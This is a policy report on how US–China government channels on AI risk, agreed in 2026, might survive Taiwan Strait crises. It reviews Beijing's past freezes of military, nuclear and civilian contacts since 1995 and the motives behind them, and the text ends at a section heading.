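# Designing US–China AI risk channels that survive Taiwan Strait crises

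## What the channels are and why a quarrel over Taiwan can close them

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a government dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents. The strongest AI systems come from these two countries, and an accident or a misread signal on one side could harm the other. But the two governments disagree about Taiwan, and Beijing has more than once broken off talks with Washington, including some unrelated to the island, to protest US actions there. Anyone designing an AI channel between them has to plan for one side deciding to stop using it.

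In this report, "channel" means any arranged way for people in the United States and China to exchange messages on AI risk, from a duty officer's telephone to an annual meeting of scientists.

### What each side holds about Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people off China's south-eastern coast. The People's Republic of China has never governed it but regards it as Chinese territory. It wants to bring the island under its rule and has never ruled out using force. A 2005 Chinese law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan separates permanently. Because China treats the matter as internal, it sees foreign support for Taiwan's government or armed forces as interference.

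The United States has recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China since 1979. It "acknowledges" the Chinese view that Taiwan is part of China without adopting that view, and it keeps unofficial ties with the government in Taipei. The Taiwan Relations Act, a US law, provides for supplying the island with defensive arms. Washington opposes any change that either side imposes by force, and most presidents have deliberately left open whether American troops would fight to prevent one.

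American arms sales to Taiwan are a constant source of tension. Beijing says they breach a joint communiqué of August 1982, in which Washington said it intended to reduce them gradually. Visits by senior American politicians are rarer but can do more damage, as Nancy Pelosi's did when she went to Taipei as Speaker of the House in August 2022. A stopover on American soil by Taiwan's president, which diplomats call a transit, can have a similar effect. China held three days of military exercises around the island after President Tsai Ing-wen met Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, in California in April 2023. Beijing usually holds large exercises in response to some other act, but they also worsen a crisis because they bring armed ships and aircraft close together. "Taiwan Strait crisis" means the period of sharp tension that follows any of these acts.

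A pending arms package for Taiwan may set off the next quarrel. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, reported in an issue brief of 9 September that a White House review was still holding up the package, worth more than $14 billion. Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and Heritage expected Beijing to press for further delay. Approval would give Beijing a familiar grievance, but delay is also a problem because it leaves the package open to bargaining at each meeting between the leaders, and those meetings have produced the agreements on AI.

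### Kinds of channel, and what it means to freeze one

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks" by who takes part. The other terms below describe what a channel is for, or what happens when one side abandons it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Official talks between governments | The meeting of American and Chinese officials on AI in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Track 1.5 | Talks in which officials take part in a private capacity beside non-officials | The dialogue on nuclear strategy that Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran with Chinese partners from the mid-2000s until 2019 |
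| Track 2 | Talks among non-officials such as scientists, scholars and retired officials, often with governments informed | The dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which began in 2019 |
| Technical working group | A standing body of specialists from both governments with a fixed calendar and a narrow task | The Financial Working Group of the US Treasury and China's central bank, which dates from 2023 |
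| Incident line | A direct link for urgent messages about one kind of event | The Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries, in place since 2008 |
| Freeze | A deliberate political decision by one side to stop using a channel | China's response to the Pelosi visit in August 2022 |

An incident line between governments is also a Track 1 channel, because officials answer it. Both of the September 2026 agreements are therefore Track 1. The AI Dialogue is a scheduled conversation with an agenda, while the AI incident channel is for messages too urgent to wait for it.

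A government can freeze a channel in several ways. It can announce the freeze, as China's foreign ministry did in August 2022, when one statement listed eight cancellations and suspensions covering contacts from military talks to climate. It can also "postpone" a meeting without ever setting a new date, or simply not answer calls. Unanswered calls are the hardest to interpret from outside, because a political order not to answer looks much like a technical fault or a slow bureaucracy. This ambiguity is a nuisance for an annual meeting, but it could be dangerous on a line for urgent warnings, since the caller would not know whether the warning had reached anyone with the authority to act.

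A dispute over Taiwan can stop talks about climate or AI because Beijing does not accept that cooperation on one subject can be separated from the rest of the relationship. In September 2021, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American climate envoy John Kerry that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. On this view, a channel exists because relations are good enough to support it, and an act over Taiwan that damages relations removes that support. American officials have generally argued that the two countries need some channels most when relations are at their worst. Both positions are coherent, but a channel needs both governments, so it has to work under Beijing's stricter position.

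### Government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Official US–China talks on AI began after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in November 2023, at a meeting in Woodside, California. Delegations from the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained of American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement. Nine days after the meeting, Chinese forces began a two-day exercise around Taiwan, following the inauguration of the island's new president, Lai Ching-te.

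The Geneva talks had no second round. Neither government announced a suspension, and the talks seem to have simply lapsed. In July 2024 Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan, and an American presidential election was approaching, but it is unclear whether either explains the missing second round. The Geneva meeting had ended without a date for the next one, and a channel with no scheduled meeting can lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

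When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement set out a shared principle but created no office, meeting schedule or contact point, so there was no channel for Beijing to freeze or for either side to use in an emergency.

AI returned to the agenda when Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed there to start a new round of talks on AI safety, and that former officials argued the talks would teach Washington something about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic setting for strategic dialogue. The Stanford project DigiChina called the promise of the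 new channels uncertain in its introduction to a specialists' forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind. Beijing put Taiwan at the centre of its account of the meeting, while the White House summary, as Fox News (2026) pointed out, did not mention it.

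Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Chinese officials may not share this view. If they do, they would see the dialogue as a favour to Washington that they could easily withdraw.

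The practical work then went to trade officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). "First" must mean first within the trade talks, since the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva. The meeting was the eighth round of these trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment.

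Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting. In 2026 a finance minister and a vice-premier with an economic brief took charge, and they also have to settle tariffs and farm purchases in the same sessions. Those items give both sides a reason to keep meeting, but they also expose the AI talks to trade disputes unrelated to Taiwan.

Xi's state visit to the United States followed from 23 to 25 September. American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, and late on 25 September the White House released a fact sheet that included both the dialogue and the line. Until then, the summit had seemed likely to yield nothing formal on AI, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, described it as ending without a formal AI agreement. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables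 and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs the next day, listed matching commitments as its seventh item.

The American and Chinese texts are short and nearly identical. Both mention exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and provide for a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a small difference in timing, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the White House's wording and "in November 2026" in Beijing's. Neither government explained which incidents would justify a message or what a message would have to contain. Berkowitz (2026) noted this gap within hours in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

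Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In an Associated Press report that ABC News ran, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level and military contacts as an attempt to give the relationship a firmer institutional basis than the two leaders' liking for each other. The attempt was at an early stage, and the same report described a trade truce that the leaders had extended by only two months.

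### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Both governments had left the hard questions for November. People close to the Chinese negotiating team told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account with links to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two sides meant to take up specifics at the next session. The account's commentary of 2 October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, reported these remarks and proposed an agenda: a common scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI governance in wider exchanges that would bring in more countries.

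On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department. Wallstreetcn's brief item on the exchange, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, records no further answer. Mao's reply suggests that the foreign ministry, which had led the Chinese side in Geneva, was no longer in charge.

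Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a New York speech on 10 November, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump had been more guarded in September, when he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

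The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. On AI, it reports only that Xi called for closer coordination. It doesn't mention a session of the AI Dialogue, a date for one, or progress on the incident channel. Five days later, the caption to an opinion column, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still said the next dialogue would be in November.

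By 5 December 2026, neither government nor the press had reported a formal session, and no document from one had appeared. Bessent or his staff may still have discussed AI privately in China, where he had planned to travel for the leaders' meeting. But a meeting that neither government will acknowledge is a poor start for a dialogue meant to prevent misunderstanding. If no meeting took place, the two governments missed the first deadline even though there was no crisis that month. The next fixed occasion is the leaders' fourth meeting of 2026, which both governments expect to hold in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

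### The warning in Shenzhen

Beijing's list of eight deliverables in September had left out Taiwan, but Xi raised it again in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua, he said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, and that AI must always remain under human control. His next reported remark was that Washington should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and "avoid major disruptions to China-U.S. relations".

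According to the same account, Trump replied that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Earlier administrations used the same wording, and Beijing has long wanted Washington to use the stronger verb "oppose". The reply therefore made no new commitment, and it did not change the status of the $14 billion arms package.

Xi did not threaten to end the AI talks, but a major disruption to relations could still halt them. One result of past disruptions has been that Chinese officials stopped meeting American ones, and the AI Dialogue and the incident channel both depend on officials who would be told to stop. Neither government's wording of the September commitments obliges the two sides to keep the AI contacts open if the rest of the relationship breaks down.

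## Which channels were cut and which were spared in past crises

Beijing's past conduct is the best guide to what it might do with the AI contacts in a crisis. China has cut contact with the United States over Taiwan at least seven times since 1995. The size of these actions varies widely. In 2022 the foreign ministry published a list of eight cuts, while in 2026 Beijing only withheld approval for one official's trip.

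The table leaves out freezes with other causes, such as the one that followed NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Governments seldom announce the end of a freeze, so each length runs from the first refusal to the next meeting of the same kind, or to a public agreement to resume where that marks the end more clearly.

| Episode | Trigger | What Beijing cut | What went on | Length | What ended it |
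|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | US visa for Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui | Visits by an air force commander and the defence minister; talks on missile exports and nuclear energy; its ambassador's stay in Washington | Trips by other generals, a port call, survey work, a medical agreement | About 18 months until the defence minister's visit | No single event; senior visits returned during 1996 |
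| October 2008 | Arms sales | Some military exchanges | Economic dialogue, anti-piracy patrols | Almost 5 months to the first policy talks, almost 10 to a declared resumption | Repeated US approaches, then a leaders' meeting in April 2009 |
| January 2010 | Arms sales | Some military exchanges; talks on strategic security and arms control | Economic dialogue, a visit to Washington by President Hu Jintao | More than 8 months to maritime talks, 11 to the US defence secretary's visit | The approach of Hu's state visit |
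| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taipei | Three military meetings and five fields of cooperation | Embassies, financial regulators, foreign ministers, leaders | 3 months for climate, 15 for military talks | Leaders' meetings in Bali and Woodside |
| July 2024 | Arms sales, among other grievances | Consultations on nuclear arms control | Military talks, financial talks, leaders | Open-ended | No announced end |
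| November 2024 | Arms sales | One meeting of defence ministers | Maritime safety talks, leaders | Almost 10 months until the ministers next spoke | A video call under a new US administration |
| December 2025 to 2026 | Record arms package | Preparations for a visit by the Pentagon's policy chief | Trade talks, leaders, two military working groups | More than 7 months | No announced end |

### Military contacts, 1995 to 2011

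*U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2013), a log that the analyst Shirley Kan kept for the US Congress, is the fullest account of the early episodes. It records visits almost day by day, and the entries for 1995 and 1996 show more contact than one would expect during the worst Taiwan crisis in decades.

In May 1995 the Clinton administration gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to speak at Cornell University. In protest, China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), ended its air force commander's tour of the United States on 22 May, five days early. Beijing also postponed its defence minister's visit and broke off talks on missile exports and nuclear energy. It recalled its ambassador after Lee's speech in June, and in July Chinese forces fired ballistic missiles into the East China Sea.

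Other military contacts continued. At the end of August the general in charge of the Guangzhou military region flew to Hawaii for a Second World War anniversary and met the American defence secretary, William Perry. American surveyors went to China in September to set up satellite tracking stations, and a US Navy ship called at Shanghai the following winter. Between 8 and 15 March 1996, China fired four missiles into waters near Taiwan's two main ports, and Washington announced that it would send two aircraft carriers. Even so, an American assistant secretary of defence was in China from the 9th to the 17th and signed a memorandum on medical exchange with a PLA general.

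Kan's log counts contacts but does not measure how useful they were. Many were ceremonial or narrowly technical, such as a satellite survey that was no help in managing the missile crisis. The exchange that came closest to crisis management was a dinner in Washington on 7 March, at which Perry warned a senior Chinese official, Liu Huaqiu, of "grave consequences" if China attacked Taiwan. The crisis later led to a better channel. When China's defence minister finally came to Washington in December 1996, the Pentagon gave him a draft agreement on safety at sea. It became the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air.

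The next two freezes followed arms sales. On 3 October 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of a set of sales to Taiwan, and the PLA suspended some of its exchanges with the Pentagon. David Sedney, a Pentagon official, flew to Beijing in December to restart them but failed. The American treasury secretary had attended regular economic talks there two weeks earlier. In January 2009 the two navies coordinated their patrols against pirates off Somalia. Sedney tried again at the end of February, and the PLA held policy talks with him that he called the best he had experienced. Days later, despite the renewed talks, Chinese vessels dangerously harassed two unarmed American surveillance ships. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed in April to improve military ties, and by late July both sides were describing them as "resumed".

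Obama's own sales to Taiwan, announced in January 2010, brought another partial suspension. The economic talks again continued, and Hu still went to Washington in April for a nuclear security summit. Admiral Robert Willard, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, even attended the economic dialogue in Beijing in May, where a Chinese general complained to the Americans about the sales. But the PLA refused to host Robert Gates, the defence secretary, that summer. The MMCA talks took place in October, and Gates reached Beijing in January 2011, a week before Hu was due at the White House. Kan thought the PLA had invited Gates partly to improve the mood for Hu's visit.

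### The eight measures of August 2022

Two days after Pelosi left Taipei, China's foreign ministry published the most detailed list of cuts in the record. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, gives the Chinese text beside an English version in *ITOW* (2022), part of its translation series. The ministry "cancelled" (取消) the three military items and "suspended" (暂停) the other five.

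| Measure | Verb | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Call between regional military commanders | Cancelled | The commanders spoke in September 2024 |
| Working meeting of the two defence ministries | Cancelled | The talks met again in January 2024 |
| MMCA meeting on safety at sea | Cancelled | The talks met again in April 2024 |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Suspended | A large charter flight took deportees to China in June 2024 |
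| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | No clear date of resumption |
| Work against transnational crime | Suspended | No clear date of resumption |
| Work against illegal drugs | Suspended | Biden and Xi agreed to resume it in November 2023; a working group met in January 2024 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | Biden and Xi agreed to resume them in November 2022 |

The choice of verb partly reflects what each item was, since one cancels a particular meeting but suspends ongoing work. "Suspended" also implies that the work will resume, which might make it the milder term, but the suspensions varied widely in length. Climate talks returned after three months, while deportation flights took almost two years. Read literally, the Chinese text on the commanders' call cancels the arranging of a call, so Beijing may have been giving up a plan rather than a regular practice.

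The eight channels that were cut had served quite different purposes for the United States. The military meetings were meant to prevent accidents, and the climate talks were meant to coordinate policy over years. On drugs, migrants and crime, Washington mostly wanted help from Chinese police. This matters for AI because channels were cut even when their subjects had little to do with Taiwan or were important to the rest of the world.

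However, the ministry left most US–China contacts off the list. Both ambassadors stayed at their posts. The foreign ministers met in New York in September, during the UN General Assembly, and Biden and Xi met in Bali in November at a summit of the G20 group of large economies. The ministry did not list the Defense Telephone Link either, though calls on an open line may still go unanswered.

The most striking channel to survive the dispute, which stopped climate talks, was the one between financial regulators. On 26 August, three weeks after the ministry published its list, American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let US inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. The two sides had argued over such inspections for more than a decade. The companies needed the agreement because American law would eventually have forced them off US exchanges without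 it.

Even during the military freeze, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, met his Chinese counterpart in November 2022 at a conference of Asian defence ministers in Cambodia. Beijing had cancelled bilateral meetings but was still willing to talk at an event hosted by a third country.

Climate talks resumed first, after the leaders met in Bali. Military talks resumed only after their next meeting, at Woodside in November 2023. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, credits that summit with both restarting the talks and stopping dangerous Chinese intercepts of American forces. Pelosi's trip explains only part of the 15-month suspension. Later disputes also gave Beijing reasons to stay away, first over the Chinese surveillance balloon that the United States shot down in February 2023 and then over American sanctions on China's new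 defence minister.

Military contacts took months to restart after the leaders agreed at Woodside to resume them. The defence ministries held their working talks about two months later, the MMCA group met after almost five months, and the regional commanders spoke after ten. Counting only the 15 months from the suspension to the summit would underestimate how long the two militaries went without these contacts.

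### Two refusals in 2024

American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in Washington on 6 November 2023, shortly before the Woodside summit. The Americans proposed another round, but on 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that Beijing had decided to "hold off" on it because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, reports that Lin said China was still open to talks if the United States respected its "core interests". Matthew Miller, a State Department spokesman, replied that tying nuclear talks to arms sales "undermines strategic stability".

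Beijing had a recent grievance. Liang lists four arms sales to Taiwan that Washington had approved since the first round, worth $300 million, $75 million, $300 million and $360 million. Congress had also set aside $2 billion in April to help Taiwan pay for weapons.

Gregory Kulacki, an East Asia specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, doubted that arms sales fully explained the suspension. He points out in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024) that Lin had also complained of other American conduct that damaged trust. By his account, the November round had disappointed both sides. The Americans wanted to learn more about China's growing arsenal and complained that they had heard nothing new, while the Chinese saw no sign that Washington would give up its policy of "strategic competition". A meeting of non-official experts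 in Shanghai in March 2024 went little better, and one Chinese veteran of these dialogues told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart". Kulacki thinks the Chinese experts' gloomy reports very likely helped persuade their leaders to stop the talks.

His last step is a guess about the motives of officials he could not question. But the timing of other contacts supports his general point. The two defence ministers met in Singapore at the end of May, after the first two of those sales. The two countries' Financial Working Group met in Shanghai in August, and the regional military commanders spoke in September, both after all four sales. The sales alone do not easily explain why Beijing would single out arms control. Beijing probably already thought the talks were worth little and used the sales as a respectable reason to leave. It is not clear that these consultations ever resumed.

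The November refusal was narrower still. Beijing cited arms sales when it declined Austin's offer to meet Dong Jun, China's defence minister, at a conference in Laos. In late October, Washington had approved radars and air defence systems for Taiwan worth up to about $2 billion in total. Robertson quotes no Chinese official, and the senior American who described the refusal to reporters doubted that Beijing's stated reason was the real one.

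There is good evidence for that doubt. Officers from both sides met under the MMCA in Shandong, China, from 6 to 8 November, according to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*, a summary on a Vietnamese research site. That was after the sales and less than two weeks before Beijing turned Austin down. Biden and Xi also met in Peru the week before the conference. Beijing thus kept contact above and below the ministerial level and gave up a meeting with a minister whose post, as Robertson notes, is largely ceremonial.

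Dong next spoke with an American defence secretary in September 2025, in a video call with Pete Hegseth. By then the United States had a new administration and the two countries had fought a tariff war, so arms sales explain only part of the gap. A November 2025 Reuters report, carried by gCaptain, described the two militaries as gradually restoring communications after months of trade tension. The MMCA group still met during the gap, in April 2025, and met again that November.

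### The arms package of December 2025 and what followed

On 17 December 2025 the Trump administration announced the largest US arms package ever offered to Taiwan. Lee and Mistreanu (2025), in *State Department announces massive $10 billion arms sale to Taiwan, infuriating China*, report that it includes medium-range missiles, howitzers and drones. Later reports put its value at $11.1 billion, more than ten times the total of the four sales before the 2024 halt to arms-control talks. Most contact between the two governments nevertheless continued, which suggests that the size of a sale does not determine the size of the response.

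Nine days after the United States announced an arms sale to Taiwan, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Countermeasures Against U.S. Arms Sales* (2025) announced sanctions on 20 American companies and ten of their executives. The sanctions froze any assets they held in China and barred them from doing business there. Arms makers have few such assets, and Bloomberg Government's *China Slaps Symbolic Sanctions on US Firms Over Taiwan Arms Sale* (2025) called the sanctions largely symbolic. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) also predicted little practical effect.

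Chinese forces then held a two-day exercise around the island, code-named Justice Mission-2025. Taiwan's defence ministry detected 89 aircraft and 28 ships on the first day, 29 December, according to a timeline by Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University. Trump told reporters he was "not worried", Focus Taiwan reported in *Trump 'not worried' as China stages live-fire exercises around Taiwan*. Beijing published no list of suspended talks, while in the same months it was punishing Japan much more heavily over remarks about Taiwan.

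Beijing did quietly call off one thing after the December announcement: negotiations over a visit to China by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under-secretary for policy. The negotiations later restarted, but in May 2026 Chinese officials told him they could not approve a visit until Trump decided on the pending $14 billion arms package. This account comes from unnamed people cited in the Financial Times' *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package*. Reuters could not immediately confirm it, according to its summary in The Standard, *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14 billion US arms package* (2026).

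The refusal looks strange because Beijing kept Colby waiting in the same three weeks that it held other military meetings with the United States. It received Colby's superior, Hegseth, who travelled with Trump and was the first American defence secretary to visit since 2018. It also sent naval officers to Honolulu on 28 and 29 May for a routine safety meeting, the MMCA working group, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted.

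By August the visit still had not happened. Sing Tao Daily (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper, attributed the delay to Beijing's anger over the 2025 sale, but it also reported a disagreement about whom Colby would meet and what he would do on the trip. He wanted to speak at China's National Defence University, and some in the Pentagon were sceptical of the trip altogether. Outsiders can't easily separate the effect of a freeze from that of a disagreement over the programme in such a delay.

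In September several people familiar with the relationship told Kyodo News that China would cancel Xi's visit to the United States if Washington approved new arms sales to Taiwan before it (The Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales to Taiwan*, 12 September 2026). This threat went further than the earlier freezes, none of which had stopped the leaders from meeting. Trump did not approve the package and Xi came, so nobody knows whether Beijing would have cancelled. That month's AI commitments came out of the visit, which Beijing had reportedly made conditional on Trump withholding the weapons.

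Wu's *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* (2026) reported that the package was still stalled days after the summit. It was still on hold in November, while military contacts were growing. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) says the two sides also discussed additional channels. China's defence ministry confirmed the meeting ten days later. Asked about reports that Hegseth and the American commander in the Pacific might soon visit China, its spokesman did not confirm the visits but said Beijing valued "strategic communication" with the US military, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

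The missing arms sale may explain much of this calm. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026), Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk argue that Beijing takes the delay as proof that it has a say in when Washington sells arms. They expect that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when Washington lifts it. Kan described a similar problem after 2008. Presidents George W. Bush and Obama had let sales pile up and then notified Congress of them all at once, which first raised Beijing's hopes and then disappointed them. If Glaser and Munk are right, the contacts of autumn 2026 are a poor guide to what would survive approval of the $14 billion package.

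### Patterns in the record

Military or nuclear contacts were cut in all seven episodes. In at least three of them (1995, 2010 and 2024), Beijing broke off or postponed talks on arms control or the spread of weapons. These talks are probably the most similar to a government dialogue on AI risk, since they also deal with dangerous technology and involve each side revealing something about its own. But some contact between the armed forces continued during each freeze, although sometimes it was only a survey team or a joint anti-piracy patrol.

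The trigger seems to have affected how broad the cuts were. Five of the seven episodes followed arms sales, and in those Beijing is not known to have stopped any talks outside military and strategic affairs. The other two followed politicians' trips, Lee's to the United States and Pelosi's to Taiwan, and in both the cuts extended to civilian subjects. Nuclear energy talks stopped in 1995, and cooperation in five fields stopped in 2022. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and an earlier Speaker, Newt Gingrich, visited Taiwan in 1997 without any comparable response.

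Economic talks survived best. Beijing did not announce a suspension of trade or financial talks over Taiwan in any of the seven episodes, and the talks continued in December 2008, May 2010, August 2022, August 2024 and throughout 2026. Beijing did pressure individual companies, through the sanctions of 2025 and, as Kan mentions, through diplomats who harassed American executives in 2010. But it aimed that pressure at arms sellers and spared the officials who run the economic relationship. The talks can still break down over tariffs or export controls.

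The safety talks under the MMCA have a more mixed record. Beijing cancelled them in 2022, and in 2010 they did not take place until more than eight months after the arms sale. But since resuming in April 2024, they have taken place every spring and autumn through May 2026, despite two refusals over arms sales and the record package. That is the most encouraging historical evidence for a modest technical channel, although no visit like Pelosi's has tested the talks since they resumed.

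Contact between the two countries' leaders survived every cut. The presidents met within a year each time, and the longest interval, from November 2024 to October 2025, included a change of American president. It is less certain that such meetings reopen the other channels. They clearly did after 2022, when the climate and military talks each had to wait for a summit. Hu's planned visit also helped bring Gates to Beijing in 2011. In 2009 the order was partly reversed, since the first policy talks took place a month before Obama and Hu met. Biden and Xi's meeting in Peru did not restart the arms-control consultations or save Austin's meeting with Dong, and Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 did not lead to an invitation for Colby. Summits have been better at ending large, public freezes than small ones, perhaps because a single postponed meeting is too minor to reach the leaders' agenda.

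### How far seven cases can be trusted

These seven cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. The two refusals in 2024 came four months apart and were based on the same complaint. Xi was in power for the last four episodes, so they may reflect his habits more than any lasting Chinese policy. His successor, or Xi in a worse crisis, could act differently.

The selection is also biased, because the table includes an episode only if Beijing cut something that outsiders noticed. In September 2011 the Obama administration announced another large arms deal, and Kan notes that the PLA claimed to suspend contacts that year too. Yet senior defence officials from both countries held their annual talks in December. Adding 2011 as an eighth episode would make Beijing's typical response look milder. Including arms sales that led to no visible cut would make it look milder still.

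Unannounced freezes cause the opposite error because they can go uncounted. Colby's difficulty became public only because people talked to journalists, and few journalists would be interested in a postponed meeting between customs officials or bank supervisors. Economic talks may therefore look somewhat safer than they are. The big economic dialogues did meet on the dates given, so the pattern is probably real, but it is weaker for the many smaller contacts beneath them.

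No Taiwan crisis has yet tested a working AI channel, and it is unclear whether Beijing would cut or spare the AI Dialogue and the incident channel. Both came out of the trade talks, which Beijing has spared, but they deal with dangers to national security, and Beijing has cut talks on those dangers in every episode.

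## Why channels are cut and what makes one costly to cut

Channels are frozen because a few people in Beijing, or occasionally in Washington, choose to freeze them, so a designer has to make that choice less attractive. Chinese officials have given some of their reasons in public. Scholars have inferred others from military writings and interviews, but these are less certain because the leaders who order a freeze seldom explain themselves.

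### What Beijing gains by refusing to talk

Suspending talks lets Beijing show anger without using force. Beijing can do it quickly, gives up little by doing so, and can reverse it later. It also appeals to the Chinese public. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, interviewed Chinese and American experts for its 2022 report *Risky Competition*. The report warned that rising nationalism may lead Beijing to prioritise publicly blaming the United States over managing the fallout of an incident.

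Refusing to talk also gives Beijing leverage when Washington wants the talks more, because Beijing can demand concessions in return. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says arms control and crisis management are among the only subjects on which American officials seem eager for diplomacy with China. When Kerry proposed in 2021 to treat climate as a "stand-alone issue", Wang Yi answered that the United States must first stop "containing and suppressing China all over the world", the South China Morning Post reported.

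Freeman and McFarland (2026) find in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Chinese experts write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage in negotiations. Kevin Chen of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that taking a call during a crisis might look like giving in too early. American officials told Crisis Group that Washington also sometimes uses crises to advance its agenda.

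Beijing usually explains its refusals to talk by citing "atmosphere". When China's defence minister refused a call from Lloyd Austin over the balloon in February 2023, his ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. This fits a position that Chinese officials hold consistently. They think crisis tools distract from what they see as the real cause of instability, Washington's failure to respect China's political system and "core interests". Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, said in *Foreign Minister Qin Gang Meets the Press* (2023) that the "genuine guardrails" in the Taiwan Strait were the three joint communiqués, the documents of 1972, 1979 and 1982 that set the terms of US–China relations. In July 2023, months after climate talks had resumed, Wang told Kerry that climate cooperation advanced "under the overall climate" of relations, according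 to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). These conditions concern the relationship as a whole, so no technical feature of a channel can meet them.

Some silences may not be deliberate. Freeman and McFarland point out that Chinese officials below the top have little authority to respond, and that talking directly to a foreign government could expose them to charges of foreign influence. They therefore wait for the leadership to settle on a position, which can take days. Victor Cha, an Asia specialist in Washington, told The Christian Science Monitor (*US-China conundrum*) that nobody in the PLA wants to take bad news to the top, and he doubted that the silence was a tactic. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, told the same newspaper that the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous". A better procedure for passing messages upwards would help if Cha is right, but not if China stays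 silent to make the caller anxious, as Green suggests.

### Seatbelts for speeders

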